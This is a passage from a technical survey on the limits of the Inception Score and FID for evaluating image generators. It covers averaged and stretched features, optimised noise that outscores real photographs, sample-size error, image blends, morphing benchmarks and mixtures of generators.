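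CIFAR-10 poses another problem because its ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, differ from the ImageNet classes that Inception-v3 was trained on. Barratt and Sharma found that the ten labels Inception-v3 most often assigned to CIFAR-10 photographs included "moving van" and "container ship", which make sense, but also "milk can" and "threshing machine". The predicted label distribution for a CIFAR-10 image had an average entropy of 4.7 bits, closer to the 6.5 bits for random noise than to the 2.0 bits for an ImageNet photograph.

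Judging by the entropies, the match between CIFAR-10's score of about 10 and its ten classes seems to be a coincidence. An entropy of 4.7 bits means that the network spreads its probability for each image over the equivalent of about 25 classes. For the score to be about 10, the probabilities averaged over all images must spread over the equivalent of about 250.

*Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) concludes that the usual interpretations of H(y) and H(y|x) both fail on CIFAR-10. Real CIFAR-10 images are not evenly distributed over ImageNet's classes, so a higher H(y) need not mean a better match to them. The network also spreads its predictions over several classes for many good images, so a low H(y|x) does not reliably indicate quality. The paper argues that the score mainly measures diversity.

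Faces are an even harder case because ImageNet has no class for them. *Learning to Avoid Errors in GANs by Manipulating Input Spaces* (2017) reports a score of 3.29 for real celebrity portraits. Its highest-scoring generator got 2.58, although most of that generator's images were severely broken. The other generators scored between 1.51 and 2.13. The paper suggests that the network's last layer is insensitive to distortions. Another possible explanation is that broken faces resemble a wider range of objects than intact ones, which would raise the H(y) term in the entropy identity.

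Barratt and Sharma recommend using the original score only for ImageNet generators, and a classifier trained on the generator's own dataset for other generators. That would fix the problem with the milk cans but not the one with wide distributions, since the classifier in the one-dimensional example was already ideal for its data.

### Agreement with human judgement

Salimans and colleagues adopted the score because it agreed with human judgment. In one test, annotators were worse at spotting the fakes that scored highest. The researchers also removed parts of their training method one at a time and found that the score fell when, in their opinion, the images got worse. The largest drop came from removing the component meant to stop the generator from producing near-identical images. Real images scored highest, and every generator that had even partly collapsed scored relatively low.

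This evidence is modest, because the annotators saw the output of one generator on one dataset and the researchers judged the other comparisons themselves. Still, Barratt and Sharma accept that the score agrees with human judgement "within a significant regime of its usage". The generators of 2016 produced images far worse than real photographs. Salimans and colleagues describe their best ImageNet samples as having fur, eyes and noses that did not combine into a plausible animal. At that level, learning to draw recognisable objects improves both a generator's pictures and its score. Most of the counterexamples fall outside that range, because someone constructed or selected the outputs to have unusually confident labels. The broken faces are an exception, but they come from outside ImageNet.

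A test by Betzalel, Penso and colleagues in *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) suggests that the score is also weak at separating similar generators. They drew 100,000 images from Image-GPT, which gives the exact probability of any image, and treated these as the real data. They trained generators of two other kinds on these images and saved each one at many stages of training. Because they knew the probabilities, they could estimate each generator's KL divergence from the "real" distribution, rank the generators by it, and compare that ranking with each metric's. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

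The Inception Score had a τ of 0.59, meaning it ordered about 79% of generator pairs correctly. FID had 0.70 (85%), KID had 0.78, and a version of FID corrected for sample size had 0.81 (90%). A similar correction to the Inception Score lowered its τ to 0.47. Betzalel and colleagues advise researchers to stop using the Inception Score. However, their reference measure, KL divergence, is closely tied to likelihood, which is a poor guide to how images look, so the Inception Score could in principle have tracked appearance better than these figures suggest.

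### Use in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, Ma and colleagues still described FID and the Inception Score as the typical metrics for ImageNet. The Inception Score has since lost favor. *AdvFD* omits it from its main results, and Vashist and colleagues omit it from their ranking of current generators. *APEX* (2026) repeats the basic objection that the score doesn't use the data the generator was meant to imitate. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026), a review of ways to judge transmitted images, recommends using the score cautiously and alongside other metrics.

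Some researchers still apply Inception Score to images very unlike those in ImageNet. *Benchmarking Vanilla GAN, DCGAN, and WGAN Architectures for MRI Reconstruction* (2026) uses it as an exploratory measure of reconstructed medical scans, to supplement metrics that compare each reconstruction with its original. The task is to recover one particular scan, so variety between ImageNet classes has no obvious bearing on success.

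*iADD* (2026) replaces the Inception network with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The procedure rescales these numbers to be positive and add up to 1, treats them as class probabilities and puts them into the usual formula, with 1,080 images per comparison. But the entries of a CLIP embedding are not classes, so a concentrated list no longer means that the network has recognised an object, nor does an even average mean that the set covers many kinds of object. These scores have the same name and formula as the Inception Score, but the human ratings collected in 2016 do not support them.

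## Averages and noise that match FID's mean and covariance

FID gives a perfect score to any set of outputs whose features have the same mean and covariance as the real data's features. Averages of real features nearly meet that condition, and a simple rescaling makes them meet it exactly.

### The score of averaged features

Suppose a generator could produce images whose feature vectors are each the average of m real images' feature vectors, with the m images drawn independently. Let the real features have mean μ and covariance S. As with the MNIST digits, averaging keeps the mean and divides the covariance by m. The means cancel in the Fréchet formula, and the square root of S × S/m is S/√m, which leaves:

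FD = Tr(S + S/m − 2S/√m) = (1 − 1/√m)² Tr S

Tr S is the total variance, the sum of the variances of all 2,048 features.

| Features averaged | FD as a share of the total variance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 8.6% |
| 3 | 17.9% |
| 6 | 35.0% |
| 10 | 46.8% |
| Unlimited (one constant output) | 100% |

Averaging pairs of real features halves their variance, but the Fréchet distance is small because it depends on the squared change in standard deviation. The standard deviation falls by about 29.3%, and 0.293 squared is about 0.086, so the distance is about 8.6% of the real features' total variance.

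In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) fit a Gaussian to each set of features. They then find the linear map that turns the real Gaussian into the generated one while moving points the smallest average squared distance. The Fréchet distance is that average. For pair averages, the map moves every point 29% of the way towards the mean.

Lee and Kim also split FID by direction in feature space. They compared pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image generator, with photographs from the COCO dataset and got an FID of 14.6. In one direction, which they associate with brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor scenes, the generated pictures had 0.56 times the variance of the photographs. That is close to the 0.5 for pair averages, but this direction contributed only 3.8% of the FID. Another direction contributed 24%, mostly because the mean shifted towards simpler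 pictures with a single subject.

Averaging similar images raises the Fréchet distance even less. The k-means averages that scored higher than real digits on the Parzen estimate each combined about six images from one cluster. If 20% of the variance in every direction lies within clusters and 80% between them, averaging six members of a cluster divides only the 20% by six. The total variance then falls by 17%, and the Fréchet distance is 0.8% of the original variance. Averaging six random images would raise the distance to 35%.

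### Stretching the averages

The averages have a nonzero Fréchet distance only because they vary too little. Multiplying each pair average's deviation from the mean by √2 doubles the variance and restores the covariance to S. The mean is still μ, so the Fréchet distance is exactly 0. For averages of m features, the factor is √m.

For example, if a single feature is −1 for half the real data and +1 for the other half, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. The average of two random draws is −1 a quarter of the time, 0 half the time and +1 a quarter of the time, so its variance is 1/2 and the Fréchet distance is 0.086. Stretching the averages by √2 moves them to −1.41, 0 and +1.41 with the same probabilities. The mean is still 0 and the variance is now 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1, so the distance is 0.

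Before the stretch, half of the averages coincided with real data points. Afterwards none do, yet the score improves from 0.086 to a perfect 0. The true Wasserstein-2 distance, which the Fréchet formula gives only for Gaussians, increases. Turning the real data into the unstretched averages means moving half of the points a distance of 1 to reach 0, for an average squared distance of 0.5. Turning it into the stretched averages also means moving the other half by 0.41, which raises the average squared distance to 0.59.

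KID also can't distinguish the stretched averages from the data in this example. It compares moments only up to the third, and both sets have a third moment of zero because they are symmetric about 0. They first differ in the average fourth power, which is 1 for the data and 2 for the stretched averages. Real image features are usually lopsided, and stretched pair averages keep only 71% of the third central moment, so KID would not be exactly zero on real features.

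Inception features probably resemble the two-point data more than a bell curve. Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues argue in *Rethinking FID* that if a network can sort images into 1,000 classes with one final linear layer, the images' features should form at least 1,000 clusters. If the classes are equally common, 99.9% of random image pairs come from different classes. The averages of many such pairs would then fall between clusters, as 0 falls between −1 and +1.

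### Why the argument stops at features

The calculation assumes that a generator can produce an image with any chosen feature vector. Averaging the pixels of two photographs does not average their feature vectors, because the network is not linear. For example, a unit might output x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, where x is a weighted sum of pixels. If one image has x = −2 and another has x = 2, the unit outputs 0 and 2, which average to 1. But the averaged image has x = 0, so the unit outputs 0.

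*When does mixup promote local linearity in learned representations?* (2022) measures this gap in trained networks. At each layer, it compares the network's output for a blend of two held-out CIFAR-10 images with the same blend of its outputs for the two images. The networks stayed non-linear overall, even when trained on blended images (a technique called mixup), unless training also penalised non-linearity in all layers. The experiment did not use Inception-v3, but there is no reason to expect that network to be linear.

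Some stretched averages also have negative feature values, which no image can have because Inception features are never negative. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0.4 and both images in a pair have a value of 0. Their average is 0, and stretching it about the mean gives 0.4 − 1.41 × 0.4 ≈ −0.17. Such cases should be common, since Luzi, Ortiz Marrero and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features*, plotted features for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and found a spike near zero.

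The derivation shows that the FID formula cannot rule out averages, but it doesn't show that anyone can make images with the required statistics. One way to test whether they can is to choose the statistics first and then search for pixels that produce them.

### Other distributions with an FID of zero

*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) proves that stretched averages are one case of a general problem. For every feature distribution with finite variance and nonzero covariance, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance, so the Fréchet distance between the two is 0.

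The proof has two cases. If the real features are not Gaussian, the Gaussian with their mean and covariance is already a different distribution. If they are Gaussian, Chen starts from the mean and tosses a coin for each independent direction of variation, moving one standard deviation forwards or backwards. The result has the same mean and covariance but only a finite number of points. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this gives the data in the example above, half at −1 and half at +1.

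The condition that the covariance is nonzero excludes only the case where all real images have identical features and the mean therefore determines the distribution. Otherwise, infinitely many distributions match the real mean and covariance, because any mixture of two distributions that match them also does.

In *MIND*, Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that a small set of points can match the mean and covariance used by FID. They place two points along each independent direction of variation, one on either side of the mean, at a distance equal to the square root of the total variance. Each pair gets a probability proportional to the variance in its direction. With 2,048 features, this requires at most 4,096 points and gives an FID of exactly 0. If images with these features exist, a generator could get a perfect score by storing at most 4,096 pictures and choosing among them with the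 right probabilities. Berthet and colleagues used the points as targets for altering real pictures, which lowered the pictures' FID but did not bring it to 0.

Others had constructed examples of this kind before Chen. Luzi and colleagues drew five one-dimensional distributions, including a bell curve, a flat distribution and two with twin peaks, with a Fréchet distance of 0 between every pair. Jayasumana and colleagues started with four identical bell curves on top of one another in two dimensions, then moved them apart while holding the overall mean and covariance fixed. The Fréchet distance from the starting distribution was 0.0 in all seven arrangements. Vashist and colleagues got the same result with two pentagons.

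*Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation* (Benny, Galanti and colleagues, 2020) compares two sets of data, each with two classes arranged as rings around the same centre. The rings have radii of 1 and 3 in one set and 1.5 and 2.5 in the other. The paper reports an FID of zero between the sets, but it averages standard deviations instead of variances. For thin, complete rings, the Fréchet distance is about 0.03. Changing the second set's radii to 2 and about 2.45 would make the distance zero, so the argument still holds.

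### Noise that outscored photographs

To test the idea on pictures, Chen started with 512 images of random noise, each 64 by 64 pixels. Chen then used gradient descent to adjust the pixels so that the set's Inception mean and covariance moved closer to those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs. The Inception network stayed fixed, and nothing in the procedure encouraged the images to look like recognizable objects.

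The finished images still looked like noise. Their FID was 24.7, while held-out ImageNet photographs scored 58.6 against the same reference. When Chen repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, the optimised images scored 31.1 and real images scored 76.0.

KID did not distinguish the ImageNet noise images from real photographs either. Its estimate was 0.0000086 for the held-out photographs and −0.000052 for the noise. Both are practically zero, and an unbiased estimate can be slightly negative. The optimisation had targeted only the mean and covariance, but any remaining difference in the third moments was too small for KID to detect with 512 images. ZID, a metric Chen proposes in the same paper, gave the noise a much worse score than the photographs.

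A second experiment used feature vectors that did not come from images. Chen built a two-peaked set of 2,500 vectors, each with the full 2,048 Inception features, and adjusted it to match the mean and covariance of a real CIFAR-10 sample. Its FID against that sample was 0.003, while a second sample of real features scored 19.5. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class version of ImageNet, the scores were 0.002 and 25.9.

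### How much of this comes from small samples

The real photographs score high, at 58.6 and 76.0, almost entirely because sampling error raises FID for small sets. The covariance matrix of 512 images can describe variation in at most 511 of the 2,048 directions. The held-out photographs vary in somewhat different directions from the reference photographs, and this mismatch raises FID.

Chong and Forsyth (2019) found in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* that this error is proportional to 1/n for n generated images. Vashist and colleagues scored random subsets of ImageNet's training images against the whole training set and got 4.13 with 10,000 images, 1.37 with 30,000 and 0.85 with 50,000. Multiplying each score by its number of images gives between 41,000 and 42,500, so these scores are almost entirely sampling error.

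The error also grows quickly with the number of features. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for Gaussian features it can grow with the square of that number. In some of the paper's ImageNet tests, the usual estimate was still noticeably too high with 300,000 images. Random variation between repeated estimates is a smaller problem.

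The noise images avoided much of this error because Chen optimised them using the same 512 photographs that later served as the reference. They could match the chance variations in that sample, which differed from those in the held-out photographs. A fairer comparison would use reference photographs left out of the optimisation. The two-peaked set scored 0.003 for the same reason, since Chen fitted it exactly to the sample used for scoring.

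In another test, Chen reduced 2,500 reference features to 128 dimensions, fitted a Gaussian to them, and drew new features from it. On CIFAR-10 these draws scored better than held-out real features, 1.16 against 2.52. The ratio was also a little under one half on Tiny-ImageNet and with features from DINO, a network trained without labels. We would expect about one half, because a comparison of two real samples includes the sampling errors of both. The Gaussian has the reference's own mean and covariance, so its draws add only one set of errors. Stretched averages of many reference features should score about the same, since averages of many independent draws approach a Gaussian.

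So the victories over real photographs depend on small samples and on access to the reference. A tie does not. Chen also made a two-peaked distribution that matched the mean and covariance of a large pool of CIFAR-10 features, and drew fresh samples from it without adjusting them to the reference:

| Features per set | Two-peaked set | Real features |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| 25,000 | 2.00 | 1.99 |

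Both scores fall together as the sample grows. Chong and Forsyth propose correcting for sample size by plotting FID against 1/n and extending the line to an unlimited sample. For the two rows above, this gives about 0.04 for the two-peaked set and 0.05 for the real features. Jayasumana and colleagues also tried the correction on their four separating bell curves, and it returned 0.0 for every arrangement. Removing the sampling error makes FID measure the difference in mean and covariance more accurately, but FID still cannot detect any other difference.

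### Constructed sets and ordinary faults

A critic could object that all these sets are artificial. Trained generators don't produce noise with ImageNet's covariance by accident, and most ordinary faults do shift the mean or the covariance. Chen's tests support this defence of FID for several kinds of fault. Chen altered samples of 200 real CIFAR-10 features, again in 128 dimensions, and checked how often FID scored a severe alteration at least as badly as a mild one.

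| Alteration | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Shift of the mean | 98% |
| Added linear correlation | 100% |
| Noise in directions where real features vary little | 100% |
| Four changes with the mean and covariance restored | 45–55% |
| Shrinking towards the mean | 27% |

The four restored changes are artificial in the way the critic has in mind, and FID did no better than chance on them. Shrinking, by contrast, changes the covariance, and generators that produce too little variety do it routinely. Yet in nearly three-quarters of the pairs, the set that had shrunk more got the better FID.

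Sampling error explains this. Let b be the FID between two real samples and V their total variance. Now multiply every deviation from the mean in one sample by c. Ignoring the small difference between the sample means, the Fréchet formula becomes:

FD = (1 − c)² V + c b

The first term is the penalty for lost variance, and the second is the sampling error, which shrinks along with the features. Shrinking the features slightly reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. FD is lowest at c = 1 − b/2V, so some loss of variety always improves the score of a finite real sample. The loss that minimizes FD is larger for smaller samples.

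Chen measured this with 2,500 CIFAR-10 features in all 2,048 dimensions. The FID was 19.50 without shrinking and 19.43 at c = 0.9. Putting both numbers into the formula gives a total variance of about 190. With that variance, the formula predicts 23.1 at c = 0.8 and 23.3 at c = 1.1, which is consistent with Chen's report that the scores at these two points were nearly equal.

We can estimate what unstretched pair averages would score on CIFAR-10 because they have the same mean and covariance as features shrunk by c = 0.707. Below, the figures for real features are Chen's measurements, and those for pair averages follow from the formula. The estimate for 200 images assumes the total variance was about the same in that test.

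| Images per set | Real features | Pair averages (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 121.0 | 102 |
| 2,500 | 19.5 | 30 |
| 25,000 | 1.99 | 18 |

With 200 images, averages of two random feature vectors would get a better FID than real features, without any stretching, optimisation or access to the reference, but with 25,000 images their FID would be clearly worse. The two scores are equal when the FID of real features is 29% of the total variance, or about 55 here.

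The same pattern may appear in an ordinary generator. Chen tested BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, with 450 images per set and a real-image baseline FID of 70.3. Truncation narrows the range of a GAN's random inputs, which makes its pictures more typical but less varied. Mild truncation lowered the feature variance from 82% to 79% of the real value and improved the FID from 90.0 to 88.7, while KID got worse. Better-looking pictures could account for part of the FID improvement. Stronger truncation raised the FID to 101.6. In a similar test of StyleGAN2-ADA, a face generator, Chen used 5,000 images per set and compared truncated output with the same generator's untruncated output. The baseline was only 5.97, and the FID rose with each step of truncation, to 6.97, 22.13 and 57.89.

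## Blended and interpolated images measured with FID

Averages of feature vectors can score close to real data, but a generator has to output images, and blending two images does not average their features, so we have to measure how FID scores actual blends. FID usually worsens when blends are visibly poor and the reference is a large set of photographs, but one set of badly blended faces scored as well as a set of clean edits. In image morphing, where researchers compare a blend with the two images it was made from, frames that stay close to those images get better FID scores.

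The most direct experiment would average pairs of photographs from one dataset, pixel by pixel, and compare the FID or Inception Score of the blends with that of unblended held-out photographs. No one seems to have published this experiment, though several published tests are similar.

### Noise and blur

Heusel and colleagues damaged CelebA portraits in six ways, all of which raised FID. Two of these involve averaging. One blended each portrait with random noise, and the other blurred it by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, using Gaussian kernels with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 4. They scored 50,000 damaged portraits at each level against the whole of CelebA.

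Averaging two photographs also softens fine detail, so the blur test suggests that FID would penalise that softening. The noise test is less informative about blends of real images because noise has nothing in common with a portrait. An average of two portraits still has eyes, hair and skin in roughly the right places, along with a ghost of the second face. Neither test shows how much the ghost would raise FID.

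### FID as a function of the mixing coefficient

Yan, Ho and Abbeel (2019), in *Natural Image Manipulation for Autoregressive Models Using Fisher Scores*, measured FID while gradually increasing the share of a second image in each blend. They worked with PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, which generates an image one pixel at a time and conditions each pixel on the earlier ones. Such a model has no compact code for a whole image, so they had to construct one. They compared two kinds of code:

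- The baseline was the model's activations, the numbers in its second-to-last convolutional layer.
- Their own proposal was the Fisher score, which records how a small change in each of the model's parameters would change the log-probability of the image.

They trained a second network, the decoder, to turn codes back into images. For each mixing coefficient α, they combined the codes of two real images as (1 − α) times the first plus α times the second. They decoded 50,000 such combinations and computed the FID against the real dataset. At α = 0 there is no blending, so the score measures only how well the decoder reconstructs images. Values of α above 0.5 repeat those below it with the two images swapped. The CelebA columns show one of several combinations of model and decoder.

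| α | MNIST, activations | MNIST, Fisher scores | CelebA, activations | CelebA, Fisher scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 24.52 | 31.16 |
| 0.125 | 0.60 | 1.14 | 28.32 | 33.85 |
| 0.25 | 2.69 | 1.03 | 36.81 | 37.30 |
| 0.375 | 12.84 | 2.21 | 46.98 | 40.75 |
| 0.5 | 25.42 | 5.43 | 51.75 | 42.38 |

FID peaks at an equal blend in all four columns. Yan and colleagues describe the intermediate images from activations as blurry, incoherent and similar to interpolated raw pixels, so the activations columns are the closest test here of pixel averages. On MNIST, the FID for activations rose from 0.68 to 25.42. The Fisher-score blends looked more natural, and their FID rose less.

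Light blending improved FID on MNIST, though the differences are small. With activations, the score was better at α = 0.125 than with no blending, and with Fisher scores it kept improving up to α = 0.25. The blending may have moved the decoder's output closer to the real mean and covariance.

On CelebA, Yan and colleagues report FIDs for all twelve combinations of three PixelCNN versions, two of the decoders they tried, and both kinds of code. In eleven of them, equal blends (α = 0.5) scored worse than unblended reconstructions. In the twelfth, with Fisher scores and a simple convolutional decoder, blending improved the FID from 136.05 to 128.36. An FID of 136 means the unblended reconstructions were already very poor, so blending could do little further harm.

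The decoder can also hide the effect of blending when we compare two methods. The convolutional decoder reconstructed images from Fisher scores so badly that activations had a better FID at every value of α. The increase in FID from α = 0 to α = 0.5 is therefore a better measure of the effect of blending than the FID at α = 0.5 alone.

### Faces blended inside a GAN

Two GANs with almost the same FID can produce blends of very different quality. *Exploiting Spatial Dimensions of Latent in GAN for Real-time Image Editing* (2021) compares StyleGAN2, which controls an image through a vector, with the paper's own StyleMapGAN, which uses a small grid of vectors that preserves spatial position. Kim, Choi and colleagues found codes for 500 test images, chose random pairs, and decoded a random point between the two codes in each pair. As in an ordinary FID test, they generated as many images as the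 training set contains.

| Dataset and output | StyleGAN2 | StyleMapGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Human faces, newly generated | 4.97 | 4.72 |
| Human faces, blended | 30.30 | 9.97 |
| Animal faces, newly generated | 8.59 | 11.10 |
| Animal faces, blended | 13.87 | 12.42 |

StyleGAN2 has a much higher FID for blended human faces partly because its codes reproduced the original photographs less accurately than StyleMapGAN's, with about three times the average squared pixel error. Kim and colleagues do not give an FID for the reproductions before blending. All the blends come from only 500 photographs, which limits the variety of both methods' output.

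Accurate codes do not guarantee good blends. When Kim and colleagues enlarged StyleMapGAN's grid from 8 by 8 to 32 by 32, the average squared pixel error on human faces fell from 0.023 to 0.004, but the FID of the blends rose from 9.97 to 12.10. They suggest that with the larger grid, the codes of real images are more likely to fall outside the region the generator learned to use.

*Editing in Style* (Collins, Bala and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest case of FID failing to penalize a bad blend. Its method transfers one part of a face, such as the mouth, from one StyleGAN output (the reference) to another (the target). StyleGAN controls its images by scaling channels, which are sets of internal values that each respond to some visual pattern. The method changes the scaling mainly for channels that affect the chosen part. The paper compares it with feature blending, which copies the internal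 values from one region of the reference face into the same region of the target face.

For each method, they scored 50,000 edited faces against FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs. Unedited StyleGAN faces had an FID of 4.4, and both kinds of edited faces had an FID of 5.4. Collins and colleagues took the small increase as evidence that their own edits were still photorealistic. But they also say that the feature-blended faces lack photorealism. When the two faces point in slightly different directions, the pasted part does not line up, most obviously at the nose. They conclude from the equal scores that photorealism is hard to measure automatically.

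They made the visual judgement themselves while comparing a rival method with their own, and they did not run a user study. The scores are plausibly equal because both parts of each blend come from the same generator and most of the target face is unchanged. A misplaced nose may shift an image's features in a different direction for each face, leaving the mean and covariance of 50,000 images almost unchanged.

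Collins and colleagues also tried Poisson blending, which pastes a region of one image into another and smooths the transition. They saw so many failures that they did not think an FID test was worth the computing time. That test would have shown whether FID detects obviously bad blends.

A lower FID also does not mean that blends are more useful. *ChimeraMix* (Reinders, Schubert and Rosenhahn, 2022) combines pairs of images from the same class to enlarge small training sets for classifiers. Its network takes the features at each position from one image or the other and decodes the result. Its images had a better FID than those of GLICO, which generates images from points between two codes, on two datasets but not on a third, STL-10. Yet classifiers trained with ChimeraMix were more accurate than those trained with GLICO on STL-10 as well. With 100 real images per class, the better version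 of ChimeraMix reached 60.4%, compared with 54.8% for GLICO.

### Using the FID of blends to predict a generator's FID

FID's sensitivity to poor blends can be useful. Many current image generators are latent diffusion models. A VAE compresses each image into a code, a diffusion model learns to generate new codes, and the VAE's decoder turns them into pictures. Developers want to know which VAE will lead to the best generator before they train the diffusion model. Reconstruction FID, the obvious test, predicts the generator's FID poorly. It compares images with the versions decoded from their own codes.

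Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID*, propose interpolated FID, or iFID, which blends images' codes before decoding them. For each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, they find the ten nearest codes among a million training images and pick one at random. They decode the point halfway between that code and the validation image's own, then compute the FID between all the decoded blends and the original validation images.

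The researchers tested iFID on 13 published VAEs. They trained diffusion models of two sizes on each VAE's codes, except for one VAE, where they trained only the larger model. The correlation between iFID and the generator's FID was between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the model size, the sampling settings and the type of correlation. The correlation between reconstruction FID and the generator's FID was between −0.04 and −0.31. For the larger model in one setting, iFID's correlation rose from −0.06 with no blending to 0.37 when the neighbour contributed 10% and 0.89 when it contributed half.

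Xu and colleagues explain this with a toy example in which the codes form 25 clusters on a square grid. When the clusters are well separated, a point halfway between codes in two neighbouring clusters falls in empty space, where no real image has its code. A diffusion model that interpolates between the clusters likewise produces an image unlike any real one. When the clusters are connected, the halfway point is still in a region with real codes, so both the blend and the generated image should look realistic. In this example, the neighbour has to come from a different cluster, which makes most sense if each cluster represents the slightly noisy codes of one image.

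Xu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that halfway blends are a rough substitute for the generator's own output. A diffusion model that fitted its training objective perfectly would only reproduce training images. Real models deviate from this solution, and earlier theoretical work found that their outputs concentrate around a surface called the ridge set. Xu and colleagues show that when little noise remains, this surface near a given point is approximately the line through the two nearest training codes.

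This also explains why accurate reconstruction can indicate poor generation. A VAE reconstructs images more easily if their codes are far apart, but that leaves more empty space between the codes. Three standard measures of reconstruction accuracy correlated negatively with generator quality, at about −0.7 to −0.85. The enlarged StyleMapGAN grid also produced better reconstructions but worse blends.

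In the examples that Xu and colleagues show, FID is consistent with how the blends look. With VAEs trained only for reconstruction, an image's nearest neighbour often showed something unrelated, and the decoded blend was not a valid image. With VAEs designed for diffusion, the neighbour was similar and the blend looked realistic. But the study tests whether the FID of the blends predicts the FID of the generator's images, and any fault that FID doesn't detect in the blends could also go undetected in the generator's images. The shared decoder is a less likely explanation for the correlation, since reconstruction FID uses the same decoder and does not correlate with the generator's FID.

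How the codes are combined also matters. If two codes have equal length and are at right angles, their plain average is shorter than either by a factor of √2. Spherical interpolation, which Xu and colleagues use by default, moves along an arc and keeps the length constant, so its midpoint is the average multiplied by √2. Scaling by the same factor gave pair averages of features a perfect Fréchet distance, but scaling codes does not guarantee the right features. In one comparison with the other settings held fixed, spherical interpolation raised the correlation from 0.78 to 0.84.

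### Image morphing

Image morphing turns one picture into another through a series of intermediate frames. *FreeMorph* (Cao, Si and colleagues, 2025) computes FID between the generated frames and the input images instead of the usual large set of photographs. *CHIMERA* (Kye, Sung and colleagues, 2025) reports a "local" FID that compares the frames with the two endpoints of the morph.

With only two reference images, we can work out which frames this FID favours. Let D be the squared distance between the endpoints' feature vectors. The reference mean is halfway between them, and the reference covariance has variation in only one direction, along the line that joins them. *FreeMorph* uses five intermediate frames. The Fréchet formula gives these scores for three simple ways of filling them:

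| Five frames | FID as a share of D |
|---|---|
| Three copies of one endpoint, two of the other | 1% |
| Even steps between the endpoints in feature space | 7% |
| Five copies of the midpoint | 25% |

(These figures divide by the number of images when computing the covariance. Dividing by one less than that number, as much software does, gives 4%, 20% and 50%.)

A method that only repeats the two inputs would therefore get an almost perfect FID without morphing anything. If half the frames copied each input and the covariance were computed the first way, the FID would be exactly zero. A convincing intermediate image, such as a plausible animal halfway between a dog and a cat, would probably have features that neither input has. The reference has no variation in those directions, so all the variation that the frames add there increases the FID.

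Even steps in feature space are an idealised cross-fade. A real cross-fade blends pixels, and its ghosted frames may have features far from the straight line between the endpoints' features, so its score has to be measured. Cao and colleagues do not report a baseline that repeats the endpoints or cross-fades them. The closest test is in *DiffMorpher* (2023), which introduced MorphBench, a set of 90 image pairs. *DiffMorpher* also evaluates Warp & Blend, a classic technique that warps both images until matching points line up and then cross-fades them. The FID compares two random frames from each morph with the input images and is averaged over ten draws.

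| Method | FID on MorphBench |
|---|---|
| DiffMorpher | 54.69 |
| Warp & Blend | 67.57 |
| DDIM | 101.68 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 112.63 |
| DGP | 138.20 |
| Diff.Interp. | 146.66 |

Warp & Blend came second of six, ahead of four methods based on neural networks, and had the best scores on both measures of smoothness. *DiffMorpher* notes that Warp & Blend's frames are prone to ghosting, and a plain cross-fade would probably have worse ghosting because it skips the alignment. But Warp & Blend's ranking shows that pixel blends can score well when the reference set consists of the images they were blended from.

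Repeating the endpoints would be easier to catch, because a single sudden jump would raise the variance of the distance between consecutive frames, which is one of the smoothness measures. FID alone favours frames near the endpoints. An earlier version of DiffMorpher bunched its frames towards the two ends and had an FID of 44.90. Spacing the frames evenly and correcting their colour made the transition more uniform but raised the FID to 54.69. *DiffMorpher* attributes the increase to the bunched frames having been closer to the input images.

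FID was also insensitive to blur in this setting. DiffMorpher blends some of the two images' internal features during part of the denoising process, and its frames start to look blurry when this part exceeds 60% of the process. Of the six settings tested, 80% had the lowest FID, at 52.47, though the differences were small, with all six scores between 52 and 56.

Human preferences agree with this FID only in part. Cao and colleagues asked 30 volunteers to choose between morphs from four methods:

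| Method | Preferred | FID on MorphBench | FID on Morph4Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeMorph | 60.1% | 141.3 | 201.1 |
| IMPUS | 17.2% | 152.4 | 210.7 |
| DiffMorpher | 14.9% | 157.2 | 292.5 |
| Spherical interpolation only | 7.8% | 169.2 | 245.2 |

On MorphBench, the methods rank in the same order by FID as by preference. On Morph4Data, which includes image pairs with little in common, DiffMorpher had a much worse FID than plain spherical interpolation, although volunteers chose it almost twice as often.

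Kye and colleagues got a different ranking on the same two benchmarks. IMPUS had the best local FID on both and FreeMorph the worst, while participants in their user study preferred CHIMERA, which had the second-best local FID. They argue that local FID doesn't account for where a frame belongs in the sequence. A frame near the start should resemble the first image much more than the second, but local FID compares every frame with both, so it often gives better scores to frames that resemble both inputs. In one of their examples, a sequence of such frames scored better than one that better preserved the stone texture and the identity of a face.

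Their replacement score measures whether each frame's similarity to the two inputs is right for its position, and whether that similarity changes smoothly from frame to frame. The score matched 80% of the preferences in their user study, but they proposed it together with their own method, which ranks first on it. *AlignMorph* (2026), a newer morphing method, still reports FID against the inputs on the same two benchmarks and copies several competitors' scores from earlier work.

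## Mixtures of several generators

Researchers can also improve FID without changing any images, by using a mixture of several generators instead of one. The mixture's weights are the probabilities of drawing from each generator. A mixture can improve the score because the generators cover different parts of the real data and together represent it better. It can also improve the score because the generators' errors are in opposite directions and cancel in the metric's averages, even though the images are no better.

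### Five face generators

*Be More Diverse than the Most Diverse* (Rezaei, Farnia and Li, 2024) mixed five published generators trained on the FFHQ face photographs. With weights of 0.25, 0.4, 0.01, 0.08 and 0.26, the mixture had an FID of 170.11, while the best single generator, StyleNAT, had 185.07.

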